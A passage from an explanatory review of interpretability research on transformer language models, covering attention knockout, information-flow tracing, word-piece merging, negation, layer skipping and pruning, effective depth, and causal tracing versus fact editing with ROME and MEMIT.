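They applied this to GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 facts that it had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". They stopped the final position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

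Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked at lower layers. The order was the same for prompts that arranged the subject and the relation differently. From these results and some further tests, Geva and colleagues derived three steps of recall:

1. The last subject token collects facts about the subject.
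2. The final position reads the relation, such as "is owned by".
3. The final position uses the relation to pick out the right fact from the subject's state.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens to the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each layer. They then measured what share of these, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the high-scoring tokens after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Most of these subject-related tokens came from the MLPs. Cancelling ten successive early MLP outputs at that position reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

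For the third step, they applied the unembedding matrix to what attention added at the final position. In 68.2% of the prompts, the top-scoring token in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer. This figure fell to 30.2% when the final position could not attend to the subject. The answer's average rank in the subject's own state was about 1,000, so attention does more here than copy the highest-scoring token from that state.

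One of their tests helps explain why freezing is harmful at low layers. They made the attention layers of GPT-2 XL read the subject's states from an earlier layer, between 0 and 20, instead of the current ones. The share of prompts in which attention produced the answer fell by up to half. Using earlier states for the other words did less harm. Those states improved greatly in the first layer and were nearly ready for use after it. The subject's column therefore probably needs the most processing before it can be frozen without harm.

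Knockout can let some information about the subject through, which Geva and colleagues call leakage. The information may have reached the final position in layers below the blocked window, or it may arrive through a word in between, such as "owned". Blocking several layers at once reduces the first kind of leakage but not the second, so a drop of 60% may understate how much the answer depends on the subject. Knockout also can't show that a connection is unimportant, because the model may have another route for the same information.

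MLPs may not play the same role in the first step in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of attention and MLPs at the last subject token in Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more to recall than MLPs did.

### Tracing routes in a single run

Each knockout needs its own run of the model, which becomes expensive with long prompts and many layers. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid this by estimating the importance of every connection from one ordinary run. Every state is a sum of vectors, such as the old state plus whatever each head copied from each position. They score each vector y in the sum x by how close it is to the total:

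closeness(y, x) = max(‖x‖ − ‖y − x‖, 0)

importance(y, x) = closeness(y, x) / total closeness of all vectors in the sum

Here ‖x‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in x. Suppose x is (4, 2), the sum of the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1). Their closeness values are 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 4 = 2. Dividing each by the total of 6 gives the first vector an importance of 0.67 and the second 0.33. The method starts from the top state at the final position and follows every connection whose importance is above a threshold, such as 0.01, down to the embeddings. On one standard task, it took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated search based on patching took 8 minutes.

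Unlike patching, this requires no second prompt. Ferrando and Voita show how much the choice of second prompt can matter, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 32. When the year in the comparison prompt ended in 01, the heads that compare numbers were equally active in both prompts, because the correct continuation still had to be above 01. When it ended in 00, those heads became less important, and the difference between the prompts appeared.

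The method measures importance by the size of a contribution. It doesn't show what would happen without that contribution, which a later layer may cancel. It is therefore better suited to surveying many texts than to proving that a particular state matters.

In Llama 2-7B, a survey of 1,000 sentences found that attention and MLPs were most active in the lower layers. Some of the most important heads copied from the previous token, and others joined the pieces of a word. Unlike most columns, the column of hidden states at a text's first full stop received almost no noticeable contributions between the first few layers and the last few, so its middle-layer states were nearly identical. Later tokens used this column much like the special marker at the start of a text. Freezing such a column at any middle layer would make almost no difference.

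### How pieces of a word merge

Earlier columns need several layers before they are useful, partly because attention heads must first join word pieces. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this step in Llama2-7B by artificially splitting words that have their own token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". They compared the state at the last piece with the state the model computes for the whole word. Near the top of the model, the cosine similarity between the two states (1 means they point the same way) was 0.91 for "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "err" and "or", which should make "error".

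These two words end in the same piece, "or", so any difference between their states there must come from the first piece, through attention. Busigin and Pinter took the attention output at "or" from the successful run and put it into the failed one. Doing this in the second of the 32 layers closed an average of 53% of the gap to the state for "poor" across 6,409 such pairs. No other layer's attention had a similar effect.

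Other pairs shared the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these, the second layer's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while its MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. The transfer is largely specific to words. For ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same replacement closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

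Longer words take more layers, though not in proportion. For words in two pieces, the state at the last piece was 80% of the way to the whole word by the third layer, and for words in six pieces by the seventh. Each middle piece passes information along during a window of two or three layers, which starts about one layer after the previous piece's window starts. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle pieces together, the last piece's similarity to the whole word fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. This was more than the combined effect of corrupting each piece separately, so intact pieces partly make up for a damaged one.

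The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but the number of layers needed for merging depended on how the model encodes position. Merging took one to five layers in models that encode position inside attention, as Llama does, and five to ten in models that add a learned position vector to the embedding, as GPT-2 does. A peak at a name's last token can therefore come at different layers in GPT-2 and Llama for reasons unrelated to how they handle facts.

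The study can't include names like "Space Needle" because it needs a single token for comparison. If the tokens in such names merge at similar layers, Llama2-7B would finish merging them well before layer 15, where freezing becomes harmless for capitals. The layers in between would then do something else, plausibly collecting facts about the subject, which is the first step Geva and colleagues describe.

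### How "not" reaches the final position

A connection can also affect the output without leading to the final position. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which models often answer with "Madrid". The eight models tested changed an originally correct answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. The researchers then traced the effect of the negation in Gemma 3-12B, which has 48 layers, using 1,540 pairs of questions where the model switched to a suitable alternative.

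They replaced connections instead of blocking them. For a group of tokens G and a receiving position, the new attention output is

current output − G's contribution in this run + G's contribution in the paired run

where the paired run has the same question with or without "not". This is gentler than a knockout, because the receiving position still gets a normal contribution from G. They applied it to four layers at a time and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved towards its preference in the paired run.

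| Connection | Layers with the largest effect (numbered 0 to 47) | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|
| "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| "the capital of" to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Other words to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" to the final position | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| "not" directly to the final position | no clear peak | 1.3% |

The direct connection from "not" to the final position hardly matters, so the effect of "not" mostly gets there through other words. After the model has passed the negation on to "the capital of", erasing the state at "not" should have little effect on the output, even though the word changes the answer.

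The row for "Spain" reflects a different process. Yoon and colleagues tested the attention weights and the values separately and found that the effect came mainly from the weights. The state at "Spain" contains much the same information in both questions, but less of it reaches the final position in the negated one. One head in layer 31 gave the words that identify the original answer 36.3% of its attention in the ordinary question and 8.6% in the negated one. When the model wrongly repeated its answer, that share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

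Each row of the table comes from a separate intervention, and the researchers warn that the rows do not establish a single chain of steps. The details may also differ between models. Subtracting the average change that "not" causes at the final position moved the preference back by 22% to 25% in two Gemma models, but the same test at layer 24 had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

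## Experiments that skip, reorder or merge whole layers

Replacing one state in the column for "Italy" can change a model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", even halfway up the model. Deleting a whole middle layer affects the columns of all tokens, yet most of the model's predictions stay the same. These results are compatible because replacing a state removes everything the model has computed so far in that column, while deleting a layer removes only what that layer would have added to each column.

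### A state and one layer's addition

A state is a running total, so of the 33 vectors that make up the state after layer 16, only two come from layer 16 itself. Their sum is the layer's addition:

d(i, l) = a(i, l) + m(i, l) = h(i, l) − h(i, l−1)

A researcher skips layer 16 by leaving out d(i, 16) at every position, so layer 17 receives the states from after layer 15. This amounts to replacing a whole row of the grid with the row below it from the same run. The two rows are usually very similar. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that neighbouring states in a column of Llama 3.1 70B often had a cosine similarity close to 1. A state from a prompt about France, by contrast, differs from the original in all the information about the country that has accumulated in the column.

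A model can need a hidden state but still do without any one of the layers that built it. In a made-up example, ten layers each add a tenth of the evidence for "Rome" to the hidden state at one token position. Skipping one layer leaves nine tenths of the evidence, but erasing the state after the tenth layer removes all of it.

Skipping a layer also changes the input to every layer above it. The higher layers may compensate for the missing addition, or they may produce errors because they were not trained on such input. The damage to the model's output is therefore only a rough measure of what the skipped layer contributed.

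### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions on ordinary text. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which makes sense because both swapped layers still add to the hidden state.

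The models were far more sensitive to changes at either end. Any change to the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, leaving them spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding that puts the token into the form all later layers work with. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly withstood it.

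Keeping 95% of predictions is less impressive for long answers. If each token had an independent 95% chance of staying the same, a 100-token answer would be unchanged only 0.6% of the time. Many changes would be harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym, but a single wrong digit is enough to spoil a calculation.

From these results and several others, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages:

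| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletion does great damage |
| Feature engineering | Builds up the meaning of each token in context | Probes get better and patching has more effect, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into candidates for the next token | MLP neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
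| Residual sharpening | Removes unsuitable candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common, and MLP outputs grow |

The test for the second stage used probes trained to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The test for the third stage counted neurons whose output raises the scores of a few tokens. These neurons appeared about halfway through the model and were most common about 85% of the way through. The test for the fourth stage ran each of five neighbouring layers twice, which made the final predictions more confident when those layers were in the upper half of the model.

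In the second stage, patching affects the output more, even though the model can lose any one of the layers. These are the two results that seemed to conflict. The boundaries between stages are approximate. One layer can take part in several stages, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### How much each layer adds

Csordás and colleagues examined what each layer adds to the hidden state, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their results come from ten problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic questions. They divided the length of each layer's addition by the length of the state it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

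Some decline is expected because the state grows as layers add to it. If all additions were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the length of their sum would grow with the square root of their number. One more addition would then be 22% as long as the sum at layer 20 and 16% as long at layer 40. This decline is too gradual to explain a sharp drop at the middle.

The direction of the additions changed at the same depth. In the lowest layers, they mostly pointed the same way as the existing state. In the rest of the first half, they tended to point against it, cancelling part of it. From the middle on, they tended to point the same way again and strengthen it. However, an addition can cancel one feature while writing another, and this measure would show only the net result.

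### Which later computations change

A small addition can still matter if later layers depend on it. To test this, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer s, and compared what each later layer l added in the two runs:

effect of s on l = max ‖d(i, l) − d′(i, l)‖ / ‖d(i, l)‖

Here d′ is the addition in the run without layer s. If layer l normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when layer s is skipped, the difference has length 3 and the normal addition has length 5, so the effect is 0.6. The maximum is over all positions and prompts because some layers may matter only rarely.

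Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added, much more than skipping one in the second half did. But the second-half layers were about as important for the model's output as those in the first half. They seem to contribute separately to the prediction, without depending much on each other's results.

In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those tokens, apart from a few near the top, and they influenced later predictions much less than layers in the first half did. So at each position, the upper layers mostly help to predict the next token and do little for later ones, though the architecture guarantees this only for the last layer.

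The low values are more convincing than the high ones because each value is a maximum, and a high maximum may come from a single token. A low maximum means that no token in the ten problems showed a strong effect, though ten arithmetic problems can't rule out rare cases elsewhere. Unlike in the other models, the early layers in Qwen 3 32B hardly built on each other's results from previous tokens, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64.

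He, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested in *POP* whether the difference between earlier and current tokens shows up in the accuracy of complete answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they skipped the top 10 of 32 layers for every prompt token except the last. Each skipped layer still computed keys and values from the state after layer 22, as in the freezing experiment, but here the purpose was to save computation. The last prompt token and all generated tokens went through the full model. For comparison, they used an existing method that removes the eight layers that change the states least, for all tokens.

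| Version of the model | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HumanEval (programming) | HotpotQA (questions on long texts) | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 79.7 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 68.3 |
| 10 layers skipped for earlier prompt tokens | 77.3 | 64.6 | 53.5 | 67.4 |
| 8 layers removed for all tokens | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 65.8 |

The model lost almost all its ability to solve arithmetic problems when it produced the answer with eight layers missing, but almost none when ten layers were missing only while it processed the question. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods don't remove the same layers.

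### The same test in protein models

Training a model to predict the next token might produce this pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* repeated the skipping test in 26 protein models from seven families, most of which instead fill in hidden amino acids using those on both sides. In these models, the researchers skipped a layer at a random subset of positions and measured the effect on hidden amino acids at the other positions.

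Late layers again had little effect on other positions. In the ESM2 family, this pattern was stronger in larger models, and in the largest, with 15 billion parameters, much of the second half of the layers had little effect. The pattern can therefore arise without next-token prediction. The models without a causal mask also had weak effects in their early layers.

The main exception was ESM3, which accepts both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure. Its early layers had the weakest effects. When the researchers predicted the effects of mutations from each layer, accuracy barely changed over the first 60% of the layers and then rose. The states for a protein's sequence and structure closely resembled each other over the same layers and then diverged. The proposed explanation is that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form and the later layers do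 most of the remaining processing. This is consistent with both changes occurring at the same depth, but no experiment tested it directly. Accepting two kinds of input can't fully explain the exception, because another such model, DPLM2, followed the general pattern.

### A map of erased states

Csordás and colleagues also erased single states to find out up to which layer the model needs the information in a particular column, because it is hard to tell this from skipping a layer. They replaced h(i, l) with the average state at that layer, taken over many tokens of GSM8K problems, and left all other columns alone. They then recorded the largest change in the output probabilities at any answer token. They repeated this for every layer and position to map the whole grid.

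In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally up to the middle layer, and erasing them after that had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and the 70B model showed the same pattern. The results were less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but erasing tokens in the second half of the model again had little effect. In the Qwen 3 models, the tokens mattered for more of the layers.

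The same study thus found both decisive states and dispensable layers. The map may still understate how many layers use earlier tokens, because erasing one state leaves any copies at other token positions intact. In Llemma-7B, adding noise at all the earlier positions continued to harm arithmetic at layers almost up to the top.

In problems with several steps, such as 3 + 4 + 8, the models seemed to use all the numbers over the same range of layers. The researchers had expected the hidden states at "8" to matter up to a higher layer, because a model could first add 3 and 4 and then use the 8.

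Csordás and colleagues' logit lens curves changed at about the same depth as their other measures. Around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, the lens's prediction began to move towards the model's final prediction, and the top five tokens of the two began to overlap more. They conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the next-token prediction. Since the lens misses some of the information in a state, it can't by itself rule out that the second half does other things too.

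### Does a harder problem use more layers?

To compare many problems at once, Csordás and colleagues reduced the effects of all layers to one number, the depth score:

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and layer 10 had three times the effect of layer 30, the score would be (3 × 10 + 30)/4 = 15. A model that used higher layers for harder problems would get a higher score on them. With 20 examples for each level of difficulty, the score rose neither with the difficulty of mathematics problems nor with the number of facts a question combined.

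They also checked whether a deeper model does anything new with its extra layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the hidden states of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer 1.5B model. The predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar computation over more layers, although they tested only this pair of models.

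Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They likewise found little change in relative depth with model size or difficulty, or in versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. But their measures gave different starting points for the upper phase. In the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, additions began to strengthen the existing state at layers 43 to 46, but the gap between the logit lens and the final prediction fell to half its maximum only at layers 57 to 60. For one small model, the second measure placed the start at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layers 20 and 24 on two other tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

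*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found, by contrast, that models settled on easy tokens, such as common function words, in early layers but needed later layers for content words, facts and reasoning. Both findings can be true, because the depth score measures how a layer affects later tokens, while this paper measured how soon the model settles on the current one. The score is also averaged over a whole problem, and even a hard problem contains many easy tokens.

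### Running layers side by side

If upper layers barely depend on each other, a model should be able to run several of them at the same time. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, tested this with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. For two layers with input x, the usual and parallel calculations are

usual: x + d₁(x) + d₂(x + d₁(x))

parallel: x + d₁(x) + d₂(x)

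When two layers run in parallel, both outputs are still added to the hidden state, but the second layer no longer receives the first one's output. Deleting the first layer also removes its output from the sum. Comparing the two changes therefore helps separate a layer's direct contribution to the sum from its effect on the layers just above it.

The researchers measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens. Llama 2 7B started at 6.2:

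| Change to the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 |
| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 |

Deleting a run of layers raised perplexity much faster. Merging neighbouring layers by averaging their weights did no better than deletion, probably because separately learned weights don't correspond to each other. These layers matter much more for what they add than for what they pass to their neighbours. This supports Csordás and colleagues' account of the larger Llama model, in which layers make separate contributions.

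However, the layers are only partly independent. A rise from 6.2 to 9.3 is 50%, a substantial loss of performance for a language model. By running layers in pairs, the researchers could change far more of the model for about the same loss, presumably because each pair could still use the results of the pairs below it.

Accuracy also fell sooner on harder tests. In a slightly different version, built to run faster on two processors, pairing the layers from 14 to 28 lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, only from 45.8% to 45.3%. Starting the pairs at layer 10 lowered it to 35.2%, which removed about half of the model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell by less than two points.

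### Many layers with similar jobs

Layers could be dispensable because many of them do similar work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* examines what this would mean for a model's loss, the prediction error that training minimizes. It splits the loss into separate terms for width m, depth L and amount of training data D:

loss = A/m^α + B/L^β + C/D^γ + a constant

A fit to about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of models gave β = 1.2 ± 0.3. The part of the loss that depends on depth is therefore roughly proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it.

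Averaging would produce this relation. Suppose each layer estimates the same overall change to the state, with an independent error. The error of the average of L estimates is then proportional to 1/√L. Near its minimum, the depth-related loss grows with the square of this error, so it is proportional to 1/L. On this account, a model trained with 31 layers would have a depth-related loss only about 3% higher than one trained with 32.

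Alternatively, the layers may take small steps along a smooth path. When simplified networks without attention were trained to imitate a deeper network of that kind, their loss eventually fell in proportion to 1/L³. When the deeper network's layers were unrelated to each other, the loss fell in proportion to 1/L. A 1/L fit alone doesn't rule out a smooth path, because networks following one also gave about 1/L before training had finished. But in real models, the additions from successive layers pointed in largely unrelated directions, which also favours averaging.

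Causal tracing should not find distinct regions in the grid if all layers did the same thing. The researchers repeated it on Pythia-12B with the Space Needle prompt and found two separate groups of layers, an earlier one that seems to retrieve information about the landmark and a later one that extracts "Seattle". They suggest that averaging happens within each group. A model could then lose any single layer of a group with little effect on the output, but not the whole group, and a state that contains the group's combined result could still determine the output.

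### When a missing layer does matter

Removing middle layers does much more harm in arithmetic. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Summaries of news articles stayed largely stable, but scores on GSM8K and on programming tasks fell sharply when certain layers were missing. Those layers differed between models.

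Shrestha and colleagues tested whether length alone could explain the difference, since a long calculation gives a damaged model many chances to go wrong. They asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and examined only the first token of the answer. Llama's accuracy still dropped substantially when a layer near the middle was missing, so the layer must contribute to the arithmetic itself. The failure in programming was similarly specific, as Qwen made many more errors in matching parentheses without layer 23 of its 28 layers.

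Retraining restored only part of Llama's ability to solve GSM8K problems. After losing a quarter of its layers, the model solved 0.9% of them. Training all its remaining weights on solutions that the original model had written raised this to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original. Longer training might recover the rest, but the original model evidently used the removed layers for this task.

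The results may also depend heavily on which parts of a layer a researcher removes. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) selected attention heads by how they work together. They recorded the length of each head's output at every generated token and scored the heads in pairs. A pair scored high on composition if the two lengths together carried information over to the next step that neither carried alone, and high on preservation if both heads carried over the same information. They ranked each head by its average composition score minus its average preservation score.

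High-ranking heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. Removing heads from Gemma3-12B reduced its accuracy on GSM8K most when the highest-ranking heads were removed first, less when heads were removed at random, and least when the lowest-ranking heads were removed first. Four other models reportedly showed the same trend.

Another experiment suggests that the middle layers add information about the pattern in a sequence. Zhang and colleagues gave the models sequences that follow a pattern, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained probes on what each layer adds to the hidden state, rather than on the whole state. They used one set of words for training and another for testing. The probes recognized the pattern best in the middle layers, where the additions also contained less information about the words themselves.

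The choice of task explains part of the difference between studies. In the comparison by He and colleagues, removing the same eight layers lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on MMLU but eliminated nearly all of it on GSM8K, and Shrestha and colleagues found a similar contrast for single layers. Most of the evidence that middle layers are dispensable comes from tests in which models predict ordinary text or choose among given answers.

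The choice of heads probably matters too, since the three orders of removal gave different results on a single task. But the ranking also tends to separate heads in the middle layers from those in the outer layers, so changing the order changes both the kind of head removed and its depth. In Gemma, the high-ranking heads were spread more widely across the layers, so the accuracy results are weak evidence about the middle layers in particular. A better control would remove the same number of random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Testing both sets on summaries as well as arithmetic would show whether the selected heads matter for reasoning in particular or more generally.

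## Whether the map shows where a fact is stored

In causal tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL, restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of a subject's name and about a third of the way up the model, recovered much of the probability of the right answer. This doesn't show that the layer just below that state stores the fact, because restoring the state also restores what every layer below it has added. A model keeps what it has learned in its weights, not in hidden states, which exist only during one run. Locating the fact would therefore mean showing which layer's weights supplied it, and the most direct way to try is to change those weights.

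### Writing a new fact into one MLP

Meng and colleagues attributed the recall of facts to MLPs in the middle layers and conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any fact. To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single matrix so that the model outputs a different fact.

ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP, W, and treats it as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k:

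W k ≈ v

These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts. The key k\* is the average of the vectors that W receives at the last token of the name.
2. Search for an output vector v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when the MLP produces it at that token. The search also tries to preserve the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a landmark.
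3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*, while disturbing its outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia text to estimate the matrix C, which summarizes the keys already in use. When W_new receives k\*, the denominator of Λ cancels and the result is v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. Suppose C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 2). The output for the key (2, −1) stays the same because that key is at right angles to k\*. The output for (1, 1) changes by three fifths as much as the output for k\*, because the dot product of (1, 1) with k\* is 3 and the dot product of k\* with itself is 5. In a real model, C reduces such side effects by turning the update away from directions that many keys share.

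Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from a dataset they built, CounterFact. One of them is that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The results for 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL were:

| Share of prompts with the desired result | Before the edit | After ROME | After ordinary training of one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited prompt | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| New answer to rephrased prompts | 24.7% | 96.4% | 87.9% |
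| Old answer for similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 40.4% |

An answer counts here if it is more probable than its rival, even if the model's top prediction is a third word. But the edits affected more than a single phrase. After the edit about Pierre Curie, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. The edits work in only one direction, however, so editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change which landmark it associates with Seattle.

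Meng and colleagues also repeated the edits at different tokens and layers. Edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when made at the last subject token and around layer 18 of 48, close to the peak in causal tracing. They took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, which spreads each edit over the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of the 28-layer GPT-J. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one after another. MEMIT also calculates all the edits together, so the comparison doesn't show how much spreading them over several layers helped.

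### Does tracing predict the best layer to edit?

In GPT-2 XL, the tracing and editing results matched when averaged over facts. If each fact has its own storage layer, tracing should also predict where an edit will work for each fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, tracing effects peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

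For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded the largest effect at any token. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers between 1 and 28, and measured success as

rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

where P is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 0.99.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

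These figures make the layer look more informative than it is. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects a difference between the last layer and all the others that the model's architecture guarantees. Nearly all the other edits succeeded, so tracing also had little variation to predict.

But the result doesn't depend on this ceiling. Success on rephrased prompts varied much more. The layer explained 27.9% of that variation, and tracing explained only another 2.4 percentage points. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

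Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the closest of these, they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. Tracing helped most here, but it raised the explained variation only from 63.4% to 66.6%.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds states that carry information about a fact in an ordinary run, while editing finds places where a change can alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so, which is close to the original conjecture by Meng and colleagues. They find this puzzling because later layers depend on what earlier ones add. The two teams cite the same 2021 study of BERT for opposite claims about whether layers can be swapped without much damage. Later experiments with swapped and shuffled layers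 partly support both claims.

The residual stream may explain more simply why edits work at so many layers. If ROME finds an MLP output that outweighs everything else added to the residual stream at the subject's token, attention at the final position can retrieve the false answer from there, whichever layer supplied the true one. This works as long as some layer above the edit still carries information from the subject's token to the final position.

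### What a successful edit proves

If edits in many places can override a fact, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show this problem with edits that target the truthfulness of answers. In a 32-layer model with 1,024 attention heads, they used probes to select 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads worked much better than the same edit to random ones. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well as the selected set, and both did about as well as training all the heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five were each enough alone.

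A behaviour such as truthfulness may be easier than a single fact to change from many locations. The result still shows that a fair comparison must use the best possible edit at each location.

The best layer for editing a fact seems to depend mostly on the model. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited three models at every layer and compared using one fixed layer for all facts with using the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, the fixed layer in GPT-2 XL scored 0.987, and the individually chosen layers scored 1.000. Choosing a layer for each fact can never score lower on the same data, so this small gap gives little reason to think each fact needs its own layer. The gap was larger on a set of biographies, where the fixed layer scored 0.826 and the individually chosen layers scored 0.890.

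The choice of layer still matters, particularly for whether an edit carries over to new wording. Edits to another set of facts using three randomly chosen layers of GPT-2 XL scored 0.85 on the original prompts but 0.59 on rephrased ones. A layer that Datta and colleagues selected using derivatives scored 0.99 and 0.82. They also found that layers selected by tracing did better than random ones, though usually worse than the layers they selected using derivatives.

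Tracing can therefore point to a useful region without locating individual facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same in models that fill in masked tokens and have no causal mask. Tracing and editing both pointed to MLPs at the last subject token in the lower to middle layers, but the best layers for tracing and editing did not fully match. Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing the edits directly.

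### When the subject's state is complete

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked instead which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly with a single token.

They first froze only the subject's tokens. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for the lowest layer at which freezing still gave "German". The average was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though some prompts needed layer 15 or 20. Since they number layers from 0, the subject's tokens could be frozen after an average of 5.6 of Llama's 32 layers and 9.0 of Qwen's 36, which is at or below the lower edge of the middle layers.

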